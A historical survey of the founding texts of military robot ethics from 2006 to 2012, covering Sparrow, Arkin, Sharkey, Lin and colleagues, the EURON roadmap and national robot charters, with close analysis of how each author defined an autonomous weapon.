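# Founding texts of military robot ethics, 2006 to 2012

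## The texts and the machines they were written about

Military robot ethics is the study of when, if ever, an armed force may leave decisions about killing to a machine. The subject took shape between 2006 and 2012, in a small number of papers, reports and books by philosophers, roboticists and political scientists. Most of these authors had autonomous weapons in mind, which, once activated, choose and attack targets without a further human decision, though they defined autonomy in several different ways. Very few such weapons existed at the time. Armies mostly had remotely operated weapons, which carry no crew and fire only when a distant soldier orders each shot. The founding texts are therefore partly about machines in service and partly about machines that military planners had promised.

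### The works in order

The first text came from civilian robotics. *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) reports on a workshop that the European Robotics Research Network held in Genoa early that year. It deals with the conduct of the people who design, make and use robots. In *The Roboethics Roadmap*, a set of slides on the project, Veruggio and Operto explicitly set aside the question of a robot's own morals.

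In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, asked whom to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. He found no satisfactory answer and concluded that armies should not deploy such weapons.

In the same year, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a technical report for the US Army on how to build a robot that follows the laws of war. He expanded it into a book in 2009.

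Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, began publishing warnings about military robots in newspapers and journals in 2007. Above all, he doubted that a robot could tell a civilian from a fighter.

The philosopher Peter Asaro published *How Just Could a Robot War Be?* in 2008. Among other things, he worried that leaders would start wars more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers.

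The broadest survey is *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, December 2008), a report of more than a hundred pages for the US Office of Naval Research. It covers programming, law, responsibility and risk.

Two political scientists published books in 2009. Peter W. Singer's *Wired for War* told general readers how robots were changing armies and the experience of fighting. Armin Krishnan's *Killer Robots*, which shares its main title with Sparrow's paper, examined whether autonomous weapons are legal and ethical.

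The last two texts are short statements from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which Sharkey, Asaro, Sparrow and the physicist Jürgen Altmann founded in Sheffield in September 2009. In its founding statement, ICRAC called for talks on arms control for military robots. Its second statement, from a 2010 meeting in Berlin, was more detailed.

| Work | Author's profession | Money or institution behind it | Main question |
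|---|---|---|---|
| Veruggio, 2006 | Roboticist | European Robotics Research Network | What do the makers and users of robots owe to others? |
| Sparrow, 2007 | Philosopher | Monash University | Who answers for a robot's war crime? |
| Arkin, 2007 and 2009 | Roboticist | US Army | Can engineers build the laws of war into a robot? |
| Sharkey, from 2007 | Computer scientist | University of Sheffield | Can a robot recognise a civilian? |
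| Asaro, 2008 | Philosopher | Rutgers University | Can a war with robots be a just war? |
| Lin and colleagues, 2008 | Two philosophers and a roboticist | US Navy | What are the risks, and how should the military handle them? |
| Singer, 2009 | Political scientist | Brookings Institution | How do robots change war? |
| Krishnan, 2009 | Political scientist | Ashgate, an academic publisher | Are autonomous weapons legal and ethical? |
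| ICRAC, 2009 and 2010 | Philosophers, a computer scientist, a physicist | The committee's own members | What should states prohibit or limit? |

These writers knew each other. *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, 2009), the press release for the Navy-funded report, names Asaro as a paid consultant, and the report's preface thanks Arkin, Sharkey and Sparrow for discussions. *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (Dabringer, 2010), a volume published by the Austrian defence ministry, includes nearly the whole field in a dozen interviews. Agreement between two of the texts is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their writers had not known each other.

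Arkin's report and the Navy-funded report by Lin and colleagues are the two most hopeful about armed robots, and both had American military sponsors. Lin and colleagues also say that they want to guide research on such robots, not delay it. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it explains why they rarely treat not building the robots as a real option, even though they list many dangers.

### The rules they argued from

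Nearly all of these authors judged robots by just war theory, a body of moral thought that goes back to antiquity. Thomas Aquinas and later writers made it systematic. The theory has two main parts.

*Jus ad bellum* concerns the decision to go to war. Lin and colleagues give six conditions: a proper authority, a just cause, a good that outweighs the evil of fighting, the failure of peaceful means, a reasonable chance of success and a right intention. Their example of a war that fails to meet these conditions is the 1969 "Soccer War" between Honduras and El Salvador, which killed many people over a small wrong.

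*Jus in bello* concerns conduct during a war. Theorists usually treat the two parts as independent. An American soldier who took part in the My Lai massacre was guilty of a war crime whether or not the United States was right to be fighting in Vietnam. The separation matters for robots because having them might lead a government to start a war it should not, even if the robots follow every rule of conduct in the fighting.

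Two requirements of *jus in bello* come up in almost every text. The first, discrimination, is the duty to tell legitimate targets from civilians and from fighters who are wounded or surrendering. It forbids attackers to aim at these protected people but allows some attacks in which they die. For example, an air force may bomb a military base that has cooks, doctors and janitors on it, but it may not single out the building where they sleep.

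Proportionality is the rule that the civilian harm an attacker expects must not be excessive compared with the military gain. Lin and colleagues give the example of a hillside held by enemy troops. An army may shell it, but may not use a nuclear weapon that kills everything within a hundred square kilometres. They define proportionality slightly differently, however, as using no more force than the goal requires. The smallest force that achieves a goal can still kill far too many civilians for what the goal is worth, and a robot that calculates only the minimum force would not account for this.

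States have turned much of this into binding law. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, consist of treaties such as the Hague and Geneva Conventions and long-standing custom. Under them, a captor may disarm and question prisoners but may not beat or starve them. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its forces may use force in a given mission. They should comply with the law, but a commander can write ones that don't. Lin and colleagues imagine an order that lets troops fire across the border into a country they are not at war with, because they have seen attacks coming from there, even attacks on someone else. They think such an order arguably breaks the law, and a robot programmed to follow it would break the law every time.

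### The machines and who fired them

The Predator, an uncrewed aircraft, was the most famous machine of the period. The United States first used it in July 1995, for surveillance over Bosnia, as Dabringer recounts. The Air Force armed it with Hellfire missiles in 2001, and by July 2006 the armed version had flown 170,000 hours, about 80 per cent of them in combat, according to Campa's *De Bello Robotico* (2019). A Predator could fly itself to a set of coordinates, but an operator in Nevada or Germany decided whether to release a missile.

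SWORDS was a tracked ground robot of about 150 pounds that could carry a machine gun, a grenade launcher or an anti-tank rocket launcher. It too could navigate by satellite on its own, while a soldier at a safe distance fired its weapons. In April 2008 the press reported that several of these robots in Iraq had aimed their guns at friendly soldiers without a command. According to later reports, this had not happened, but there had been malfunctions during development and testing. Lin and colleagues leave the matter open. They also cite a case from October 2007, when a semi-autonomous South African army cannon malfunctioned, killing nine friendly soldiers and wounding fourteen.

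Other guns could fire without a person. The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun mounted on warships. Its computer searches for incoming missiles, tracks them, assesses the threat, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target. The Navy used the fully automatic mode only as a last line of defence. The Army set up a land version in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar shells, and the main worry there was debris falling on nearby civilians. In South Korea, Samsung Techwin developed a sentry gun, the SGR-A1, for the demilitarised zone on the border with the North. Its cameras could pick out a person by starlight, and either a soldier or the robot itself could fire its machine gun.

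In their automatic modes, the Phalanx and the Korean gun were fully autonomous weapons. But both worked in places where their owners had mostly removed the problem of telling lawful targets from everyone else. A missile closing on a warship is a military target, and the South Korean army presumed that anyone in the demilitarized zone was an enemy. Lin and colleagues accept that presumption and say that the gun has no need to separate friend from foe. This seems too quick, because a soldier who crosses the line to surrender is also in the zone and is protected by law.

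Sparrow also discussed weapons that people seldom call robots, such as the American LOCAAS, a small jet-powered munition with a laser radar that was then in development. It was meant to search 33 square miles, identify missile launchers or armoured vehicles, choose among three warhead settings and attack. Sparrow's argument was about the more intelligent machines he expected to follow existing fire-and-forget weapons, which he did not think raised ethical questions beyond those of other long-range arms. Lin and colleagues also made clear that no robot in the field had full autonomy in a wide range of situations.

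### The targets of Congress and the "robot army"

The authors expected autonomy to arrive soon because of official plans, two in particular. In 2000 the US Congress set targets for a third of deep-strike aircraft, which attack far behind enemy lines, to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The other plan was Future Combat Systems, an Army programme to replace the main battle tank with a network of lighter vehicles, many of them without crews. Sparrow reported that this "robot army" was due in 2012.

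Lin and colleagues call the targets mandates and deadlines, and they feared a rush to field badly designed robots. The law is milder. U.S. Congress' *HR 5408*, whose text became the defence authorisation act for 2001, describes the two targets as "a goal" of the armed forces. It refers to "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", and its definitions cover remotely controlled, semi-autonomous and autonomous machines. The services could therefore have met both targets without letting a computer decide when to fire. Congress also reserved $100 million for demonstration programmes, which created some pressure, but only to remove crews from vehicles.

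The air target was not met. The law counted only the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft then in the plans, plus at least thirty unmanned aircraft able to get through working enemy air defences, so Predators did not qualify. The Navy's X-47B, a jet of roughly the right type, first flew on 4 February 2011, after the deadline, and Campa describes it as a prototype even then. In 2010 GAO, the audit office of Congress, was still asking the Pentagon to explain how unmanned aircraft fitted into its needs for tactical aircraft. Meanwhile, the types that did not count towards the target multiplied. Dabringer gives 167 unmanned aircraft in the American forces in 2001 and more than seven thousand in 2010.

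The ground target depended on Future Combat Systems because the law counted only vehicles that the Army bought through that programme. *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (Pernin, Axelband and colleagues, 2012) calls it the largest and most ambitious acquisition the Army had ever planned. In April 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, recommended cancelling the programme's manned vehicles, and the Pentagon ended the whole programme that year. IEEE Spectrum's *US Army's Future Combat Systems Program Formally Terminated* reported at the time that some of the unmanned vehicles and sensors would continue as separate projects.

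One of the survivors, the Autonomous Navigation System, shows roughly how far the technology had got. It was a package of sensors and software that would let a ground vehicle follow a road, another vehicle or a walking soldier. It played no part in choosing targets. GAO's *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012) records that about 90 per cent of the hardware and 75 per cent of the software were complete when the Army cancelled it in 2011. The unfinished work included driving at higher speeds and following a soldier safely. A team of robotics experts had found that its basic navigation offered little that six rival systems, including Google's driverless car, did not. However, it could work off-road, unlike some of the others, and the commercial systems had hardly been driven off paved roads. As of August 2012, the Pentagon had no validated requirement for any self-driving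 ground vehicle.

Before the 2015 deadline, the Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, conceded that the service would fall well short of the one-third target, which had proved too expensive and too technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*. In 2024 the Army was still awaiting prototypes of a Robotic Combat Vehicle and planned to field it to the first unit in fiscal 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program*.

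The authors were right that unmanned weapons would spread quickly, but they trusted the official timetable for ground robots too much. The manager of Future Combat Systems had assured Sparrow that a person would approve every decision to use lethal force. Sparrow expected this promise to be abandoned in time, because the pace of battle keeps rising and a human operator slows the machine down. The programme's cancellation doesn't refute his argument.

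In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued a policy on autonomy in weapons, and Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Until then, a few dozen scholars had debated the ethics of military robots largely among themselves. The founding period ends in 2012 because officials, diplomats and large organisations took up the debate after that.

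## What the authors meant by an autonomous robot

In the founding period the authors had no agreed definition of "robot" or "autonomy". Lin and colleagues searched the publications of the large robotics organisations and found only a standard for industrial arms. In Dabringer's interviews, Sharkey expected any treaty on armed unmanned systems to run into problems of definition, such as whether a cruise missile counts as one. Krishnan expected the same trouble with "robot" and "autonomy". Each author therefore used their own definition, and these definitions differed even on how to classify weapons that armies already owned.

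### Freedom from outside control

Lin and colleagues define a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. This excludes a sensor that drifts on the wind and drops its payload when a switch trips, because it has no power of its own. It also excludes a personal computer, which can't exert force on its surroundings beyond ejecting a disc tray or a sheet of paper, and a remote-controlled toy car, which makes no decisions. A robot doesn't have to travel, so a fixed gun on a swivelling mount qualifies, and a robot may carry a crew.

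Lin and colleagues say a robot "thinks" if it makes some decisions without an outside controller and so at least appears to deliberate. Processing data is not enough, since most household electronics would then qualify. Their definition of autonomy is similar. An autonomous machine can operate in the real world "without any form of external control" for extended periods once someone has activated it, though perhaps only in some of its functions. Every robot is therefore autonomous to some degree, and they concede in a footnote that the phrase "autonomous robot" is strictly redundant.

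They recognize that a program is also a kind of outside control, because somebody wrote it, so no machine could be autonomous if programmers counted as controllers. They therefore stipulate that programmers and designers don't count. A robot can then be fully autonomous even if its code and surroundings determine everything it does. They also set aside free will, personhood and moral responsibility, though not legal responsibility.

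This definition is workable, but Lin and colleagues don't stick to it. They discuss a proposal by Patrick Hew, of Australia's defence science agency, to measure autonomy by how long a system runs before it checks back with a person. A landmine never checks back, so its autonomy on this measure is infinite. They reject the measure as irrelevant to ethics, because they think the ethical issues come from a machine's ability to make unforeseen or undesirable choices. But Hew's measure is roughly their own definition applied to length of time, and two pages later they say that autonomy does not imply unpredictability. They also bring back moral agency in another footnote, which describes a spectrum from bacteria, through children, some animals and some existing robots, to "fully-autonomous, moral agents".

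### Ends of its own

Sparrow begins with a much weaker sense of "autonomous". He notes that people often call a weapon autonomous when it is merely "fire and forget", meaning that it can work out its own trajectory or pursue its target to some limited extent. In this sense, he lists cruise missiles, torpedoes and unmanned aircraft as autonomous weapons already in use.

Sparrow's argument concerns machines that would act for reasons based on internal states that work like beliefs, desires and values. Such a machine would revise these states as it learned from experience, so even its makers could not fully predict its behavior. A fully autonomous machine would act on ends it had in some sense chosen. Sparrow takes no position on how much of this autonomy any weapon will achieve. He expects intelligent weapons to be too autonomous for anyone else to be held responsible for their actions, but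 not autonomous enough to be held responsible themselves.

Sparrow says that unpredictability is not enough for autonomy. A machine that behaved at random would not be autonomous, and nobody thinks that artillery shells have wills of their own, though they sometimes land in the wrong place. By contrast, a child whom a commander sends to kill a particular person may be a more reliable weapon than a bomb dropped from a great height. The child will probably kill the right person but could do otherwise, and Sparrow bases autonomy on this ability to do otherwise. He admits that the nature of this ability must remain "somewhat mysterious".

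The LOCAAS munition falls between Sparrow's two senses of "autonomous". A fire-and-forget missile pursues a target that somebody has picked, while a self-directed machine has aims of its own. LOCAAS would pick out a missile launcher for itself, but only because its designers had listed missile launchers as targets. Sparrow writes that the commander can't fairly take the blame if machines are "really choosing their own targets", but he doesn't say whether matching a laser image against a list is really choosing.

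### Arkin, Sharkey and Krishnan

The robot Arkin wanted to build shows most clearly what he meant by autonomous. Homan (2011), in *Will the human disappear in future warfare?*, a lecture by a retired Dutch general, summarises the plan. People would still set the mission and write the limits into the software. The robot would decide for itself whether to fire, unless its coded rules forbade the shot, and would record human commands and overrides. So no one supervises Arkin's robot at the moment of firing, but it pursues goals set by people and is supposed to be predictable at least in what it will not do.

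Sharkey uses "autonomous" in a similar sense. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he describes autonomous robots as machines that locate their targets and destroy them without human intervention. He denies that they have any agency, arguing that a robot follows instructions as a thermostat does, only with greater complexity. When a Pentagon official said that robots don't get hungry or afraid and don't forget their orders, Sharkey replied that the same is true of a landmine and his washing machine. He thinks that words borrowed from human psychology lead readers to credit a program with abilities it lacks. But he finds such words hard to avoid himself, and in *Killing Made Easy* (2012) he warns of robots that can "decide who, where, and when to kill".

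In the same chapter, Sharkey considers how far the weapon can go, which the other definitions leave out. The BLU-108 is an American bomb component that releases four small warheads, which look for hot objects of a certain height and attack them. Sharkey calls it "debatably a form of robot". It can't tell a tank from a bus, but it only reaches about 820 feet in any direction, so the person who drops it can check what is there. A mobile robot can go as far as its fuel or battery allows. This distinction seems more useful than most of those about thinking, because range directly affects how much the person who launches the weapon can know about what it will meet.

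Krishnan's 2009 book, as Homan reports it, sorts machines into three grades of autonomy. A machine with pre-programmed autonomy follows instructions it has been given. Examples are mines, smart bombs, cruise missiles and the Phalanx, although the Phalanx responds to a wider range of events. A machine with supervised autonomy does most things for itself, but a person normally controls targeting and weapons release. Krishnan's examples are the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper. Complete autonomy requires no human input and often includes learning. In 2009 it existed only in research laboratories.

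Oddly, the Predator, which can't fire without a human, is a grade above the Phalanx, which can. Krishnan was grading the variety of things a machine can do, which has little to do with who decides to kill. He later changed the scheme in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Future of War*, a 2013 essay for the website E-International Relations. There he distinguished weapons that attack one predetermined target, weapons that apply fixed rules, and machines that learn for themselves, and he attributed "true autonomy" only to the machines that learn.

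### Five weapons

The table applies four of these definitions to the same five weapons. Verdicts in italics follow from the definition where the author gave none. Arkin's usage would lead to much the same verdicts as Sharkey's.

| Weapon | Lin and colleagues | Sparrow | Sharkey | Krishnan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Not a robot; autonomous in one passage but not in another | *Not autonomous* | *Not an autonomous robot* | Pre-programmed autonomy |
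| Phalanx | A robot that makes the decision to fire | *Between his two senses* | *Autonomous* | Pre-programmed autonomy |
| LOCAAS | *Probably a robot* | Autonomous, *but between his two senses* | *Autonomous* | *Pre-programmed autonomy* |
| Predator | A robot, because it can navigate | Autonomous, *in the weak sense* | A robot with a person in the loop | Supervised autonomy |
| South Korean sentry gun | A robot, autonomous in automatic mode | *Between his two senses* | *Autonomous in automatic mode* | Able to operate autonomously |

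The landmine is the hardest case. In their survey of military machines, Lin and colleagues allow that mines "may be considered as autonomous" but deny that they are robots, because a pressure switch doesn't think. If a mine were a robot, they say, a trip wire would be one too. In their appendix, they call it incoherent to ascribe autonomy to a landmine or a toaster. Both remarks reflect the sensible view that a mine is too simple to be of interest. But a simple device can still operate without outside control, and nobody controls a mine once a soldier has buried and armed it.

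A mine has no aims, so it can't be autonomous in Sparrow's strong sense. Yet he thinks anti-personnel mines are immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for who gets killed. His complaint about intelligent robots is very similar, which suggests that some of his worry would apply even if no machine ever formed an aim.

LOCAAS is hard to classify as either a robot or a munition. Lin and colleagues don't count today's cruise missiles and torpedoes as robots, although elsewhere they say that modern torpedoes may count as unmanned underwater vehicles because they are partly autonomous. They would count a future "smart" mine as a robot if it could discriminate among targets and act on the world in some way other than exploding. LOCAAS would meet the first condition, but they give no rule for deciding whether flying around would satisfy the second. Sharkey has less difficulty with such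 cases because he asks only whether a person intervenes. He discusses a similar weapon, the Israeli Harpy, which detects radar signals, checks them against a database and dives on any that are not friendly, but can't tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft site or the roof of a school.

Whether anyone supervises the Predator or the Korean gun can change while the hardware stays the same. The gun has its two modes, and Krishnan told Dabringer that a software upgrade could in theory turn a Predator into an autonomous weapon, perhaps with no visible change. Supervision therefore depends partly on how an army uses a weapon, and an inspector could not always tell by looking at the machine.

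### Three properties under one word

Much of this disagreement goes away if one replaces the question of whether a weapon is autonomous with three others: whether anyone supervises its attacks, whether anyone can predict them, and whether it has goals of its own.

A weapon can operate unsupervised without being unpredictable or having desires of its own. The Phalanx gun in automatic mode is an example, since the Navy knows what it will shoot at.

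Unpredictability can also occur alone, as in Sparrow's example of stray shells. Lin and colleagues give two reasons to expect more of it in robots. Teams of programmers write millions of lines of code that no member knows in full, so parts of a program can interact in ways that nobody has tested. And if designers could predict what a robot would learn, they would program it in directly.

Whether a machine is predictable also depends on what one is trying to predict. The designer of a mine knows exactly what sets it off but not who will step on it. The designer of a learning machine may not know what will set it off either. Sparrow relies on something like this distinction in a later paper, *Robots and Respect*, where he requires that some uncertainty remain about what an autonomous weapon will attack "and why", even when it works perfectly. If uncertainty about the victim were enough, a landmine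 would count as autonomous. Requiring uncertainty about the reason as well excludes the Phalanx, which Sparrow there calls merely automatic.

No weapon of the period had aims of its own. The nearest example in the literature is Sparrow's child soldier, who may be predictable and may even have an adult supervisor nearby, but still has aims that nobody else supplied.

These properties lead to different questions. An author who means "unsupervised" will ask about reliability, including how often the machine hits the wrong thing, in what surroundings, and whether it does worse than a soldier would. Trials could in principle answer this. If the author means "self-directed", the question is who is to blame, and trials don't help much with that because a machine with an excellent record could still do something that no person chose. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, complained that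 the lack of a coherent definition led people to conflate legal, ethical and policy arguments, a complaint that also fits the founding texts.

Sharkey and Arkin both had in mind an unsupervised robot that follows coded rules, and they disagreed about whether it could ever work well enough. Sparrow and Arkin were partly discussing different machines. Sparrow's strongest argument is about a machine with ends of its own, whereas Arkin was proposing one that would have none, so Arkin could accept the argument and still build his robot.

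Sparrow could reply that the unpredictability of a robot that learns is enough to raise difficult ethical questions, whether or not the robot chooses its own ends. Lin and colleagues say a useful robot will have to learn, because nobody can program one for every eventuality, least of all in war, and learning would make Arkin's robot less predictable. Krishnan thought no military was likely to want a weapon that was inherently unpredictable and might be clever enough to refuse an order. If he is right, Sparrow's self-directed machine may never be built, and the weapons that armies do field will look more like LOCAAS, which falls between Sparrow's two senses of "autonomous".

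## Roboethics roadmaps and codes for robot makers

The earliest founding text came from a discussion that had little to do with war. Robots were about to move from factories into homes and hospitals, and some of the engineers building them wanted to work out their duties before a disaster forced them to. In *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio (2005) pointed to nuclear physics and genetic engineering, where researchers had faced the ethics of their work only under pressure from dramatic events.

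### Sanremo and Genoa

Veruggio coined the word "roboethics" in 2002 and introduced it at a symposium held in Alfred Nobel's former villa in Sanremo, Italy, on 30 and 31 January 2004. Veruggio's School of Robotics organised the symposium with a robotics laboratory in Pisa and a theological institute in Rome, and invited philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists as well as roboticists.

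One of the anthropologists, Daniela Cerqui, described three attitudes among the roboticists. Some saw their work as purely technical and felt no moral responsibility for it. Others cared about near-term matters, such as whether robots would respect social conventions and help old people. The rest worried about long-term ones, such as the gap between rich and poor countries. Cerqui didn't mention war in her summary.

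Arkin told Ubois in an interview that the invitation to the Sanremo meeting was one of several events that made him start taking responsibility for what his field produced. Another was a video of an Apache helicopter attack that he thought verged on a violation of the Geneva Conventions. He recalled meeting people at Sanremo from the Vatican, from the Pugwash movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, and from "the Geneva Convention", presumably meaning a body concerned with the laws of war. In the same year, the robotics society of the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, set up a three-member committee on roboethics that included Arkin.

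The European Robotics Research Network (EURON) paid for the next meeting, a workshop in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. The organisers chose participants for their earlier work on the ethics of technology, openness to other cultures and interest in applied ethics, but did not ask for knowledge of armies or the laws of war. More than fifty scientists and technologists contributed to the resulting *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* of July 2006.

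### What the roadmap covers

EURON already had a technical roadmap, which looked twenty years ahead. Veruggio limited the ethical roadmap to about ten years because he wanted to discuss only reasonably foreseeable developments. He therefore left out consciousness, free will and emotion in robots, along with the questions of whether people may treat robots as slaves and whether robots have rights. In Veruggio and Operto's *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, an interview published in 2010, Veruggio added the blunter reason that every human being should have human rights before anyone discusses rights for robots.

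The roadmap sorts robots into eight fields according to the problems they raise for society: humanoids, factory robots, home robots, networked robots, outdoor robots, medical robots, military robots, and robots for education and entertainment. For each field, it briefly lists benefits, problems and recommendations. Veruggio warns that the roadmap offers neither answers nor a declaration of principles, since nobody had authorised the Genoa group to draw up such a declaration.

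Its most practical advice is in the chapter on humanoids. Operators should be able to limit a robot's autonomy whenever they can't guarantee it will behave correctly. A robot should carry a recorder like an aircraft's black box, a serial number like a car's, and hardware and software keys against illegal use. These demands would be sensible for armed robots, perhaps more so than for any other kind, but the contributors propose them as rules for commercial robots and don't repeat them in the military chapter.

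The roadmap refers to international declarations and treaties for its moral principles. The list runs to several pages and includes the Nuremberg Code on medical experiments, the Biological Weapons Convention and a European directive on laboratory animals, but not the Geneva Conventions.

### One page on war

The military chapter takes up about one of the forty-two pages. Home robots get roughly the same space and medical robots slightly more. Humanoids get about three pages, and educational robots, toys and entertainment get more than two.

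The chapter has three headings. "Intelligent weapons" covers autonomous tanks, smart missiles, robot submarines and unmanned aircraft. "Robot soldiers" are humanoids that would replace human soldiers one for one in city fighting and on patrol, so that an army could keep its existing rules of engagement. "Superhumans" are human soldiers with powered exoskeletons and artificial senses. The selection is odd for a document with a stated limit of ten years into the future. Humanoid soldiers have their own heading, though no army fielded them in the following decade. Remotely piloted bombers share one bullet point with spy planes, even though they were already being used to kill people.

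Veruggio and his contributors list four benefits: military superiority, fewer deaths in the army that has the robots, better performance from enhanced soldiers, and "unemotional behaviour, potentially more ethical than humans". Only the last could benefit people on the other side. It is also the central claim of Arkin's later work, but here it takes up half a line and has no supporting argument.

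There are six problems. A robot may not cope with the disorder of a hostile environment. A robot that learns may behave unpredictably. It may be unclear who is liable for a robot's "misbehaviours or crimes". People in mixed teams with robots may suffer psychologically. People may also have trouble telling humans from robots. Enhancement may overstress and dehumanise soldiers.

The 2006 roadmap already briefly mentioned unpredictability and the question of blame, on which Sparrow built his argument. But its entries on learning and liability also appear almost word for word in its chapter on home robots. The contributors seem to have regarded a war crime as the same sort of problem as an accident with a home robot, and the roadmap does not discuss why a killing in war might need different treatment. It also omits a robot's difficulty in telling a civilian from a fighter, though it mentions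 the difficulty of telling a human from a robot.

More strangely, the roadmap presents saving soldiers' lives simply as a benefit, omitting a concern that Veruggio had raised himself. In his 2005 paper, under the heading of deliberate abuse and terrorism, he wrote that war would be "far less costly" if people no longer had to worry about human life. This is close to the threshold argument, Asaro's worry that robots make war easier to start.

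The recommendations, none of which would stop a weapon or change its design, are to promote public debate about the problems facing democracies, encourage critical thinking among roboticists who do military research, and form working groups on compliance with unspecified "international regulations".

In the introduction, Veruggio calls military robots, and their possible use against populations without such technology, serious enough for "a focused and tailor-made investigation". The chapter is only one page long, which is thin if it is meant to be that investigation. Elsewhere he remarks that robotics had not yet had to deal with practical ethical cases or dramatic situations. This was already out of date, because armed Predators, which were robots by the roadmap's own classification, had been in combat for years.

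### The ethics of makers and the ethics of machines

Veruggio insisted that roboethics is about people. The interview with Veruggio and Operto distinguishes it from an "ethical chip" in the hardware or ethical behaviour in the software. Attempts to build moral rules or judgment into a machine belong to a different field, now usually called machine ethics.

One of his reasons was that robots in 2006 had nothing like human understanding, and he thought that words such as "intelligence" and "emotion" led people to forget this. He suggested marking such words with an asterisk when they refer to a machine, so that a robot would have "intelligence*". He also argued that roboethics had to take root in society first, because otherwise the groundwork for putting artificial ethics into a robot's control system would be missing.

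Veruggio and Operto (2006), in *Roboethics*, repeat the separation, yet one of their open questions is how far one can go in "embodying ethics in a robot". They were right to leave that open, because the separation is hard to keep for an armed robot. It stops a manufacturer from blaming the machine, but whoever designs an autonomous gun has to decide when it fires, and that decision becomes a rule in the software. Arkin could agree that he, not the robot, was the moral agent, and go on writing the rules. The roadmap exceeds its own limits when it lists "more ethical than humans" as a benefit, because that is a claim about the conduct of robots, which Veruggio had said he would not examine.

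### South Korea's charter

Veruggio thought Japan and South Korea approached such questions more pragmatically than Europe did, and he hoped their example would encourage Europeans to write actual rules. South Korea was more ambitious than Japan. In March 2007 its Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy promised a Robot Ethics Charter by the end of the year. According to TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter*, the charter was to cover robot development, users' ethics, and standards for rebuilding and destroying robots.

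In May Reuters reported that a task force of twelve, including scientists, doctors and psychologists, was working on the draft. They meant to protect humans from harm and robots from abuse, and were likely to follow the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being.

Such a charter could hardly cover the sentry robot with a machine gun that South Korea had unveiled the year before, and its drafters left military robots out. AFP (2007) quoted one of the people involved as saying that military robots would need separate rules because legal liability might create a hurdle for manufacturers. This reason is revealing because it is about the position of the companies that make such machines.

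The ministry missed its deadline. Parliament gave the charter a legal basis in 2008 with the *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act*, which requires the government's plans for the robot industry to cover putting the charter into practice, but the charter seems to have still been only a draft in 2011. The Act's implementing decree, in the version from the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2024), still has an article on the charter's content and another on a robot ethics advisory committee. The separate military rules would have been a further step beyond the charter.

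### The British principles and their exception

In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences and the other for the arts and humanities, invited roboticists, lawyers and social scientists to a workshop. The group's five Principles of Robotics, which appeared in 2011, are addressed to the people who design, sell and use robots. Besides the rule on killing, they state that people, not robots, are responsible for what robots do, that robots are products and must be safe, that a robot should not deceive vulnerable users about being a machine, and that it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. The principles do not include the South Korean idea of protecting robots from abuse, because the group regarded a robot as a tool.

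The first principle is that nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm humans, except in the interests of national security. In its commentary, the group compared robots to knives and guns, which most societies allow but control, and said the rule was essential for people to accept robots as safe in civil life.

In civilian life, the rule forbids a company to sell householders a robot that shoots burglars, and probably forbids armed robots for ordinary police work. But the main customers for robots designed to kill are armed forces, and a defence ministry can describe nearly everything it buys as serving national security. The national security exception therefore covers most of the machines that Sparrow, Sharkey and Arkin were arguing about.

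By writing the exception into the rule, the group also accepted that building a robot to kill people can be legitimate, and it attached no special condition, such as a human in the loop. It could have said instead that military robots were outside its competence, as the South Koreans more or less did. "National security" is a looser test than anything in just war theory, since a government can start an unjust war in its name. The wording also doesn't specify whose security counts, which would matter to a British company selling abroad. Another of the principles requires robots to comply with existing law as far as practicable, which includes the laws of war, but those would have applied anyway.

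The words "solely or mainly" create a second loophole. The Predator's original designers built it for surveillance, so they would have complied with the principle even without the exception.

### Why the texts about war had more influence

Some participants in the military debate came from roboethics and met through it. Arkin went from the Sanremo meeting to the IEEE committee, and his interest in the ethics of military robots came partly from Sanremo. Roboethics also established early on that engineers are responsible for what they build, which several later authors took for granted. It is harder to show that the roadmap influenced anyone's argument. The roadmap raises some of the same questions as Sparrow and Arkin, but any thoughtful person might have listed them in 2006.

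Part of the trouble was the roadmap's format. Readers who disagreed with Sparrow's argument about blame could look for a faulty step, but a bullet point reading "assignment of liability" makes no argument to dispute. The roadmap also leaves out the rules that soldiers and their lawyers already used. *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe* (2008), from a European research project that followed up similar questions, found few regulations that deal explicitly with robots but a vast number that might apply to them. The armed forces were among the fields it covered. For an armed robot, most of the useful work lay in applying existing rules, and writers who started from the laws of war could begin that work at once.

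The audiences also differed. Arkin and Lin and colleagues had military sponsors who could buy the machines or refuse them. Veruggio wrote the roadmap for civilian roboticists, and every page is marked "restricted circulation". *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, his conference paper of December 2006, presents the roadmap's chapter on humanoids as a sample.

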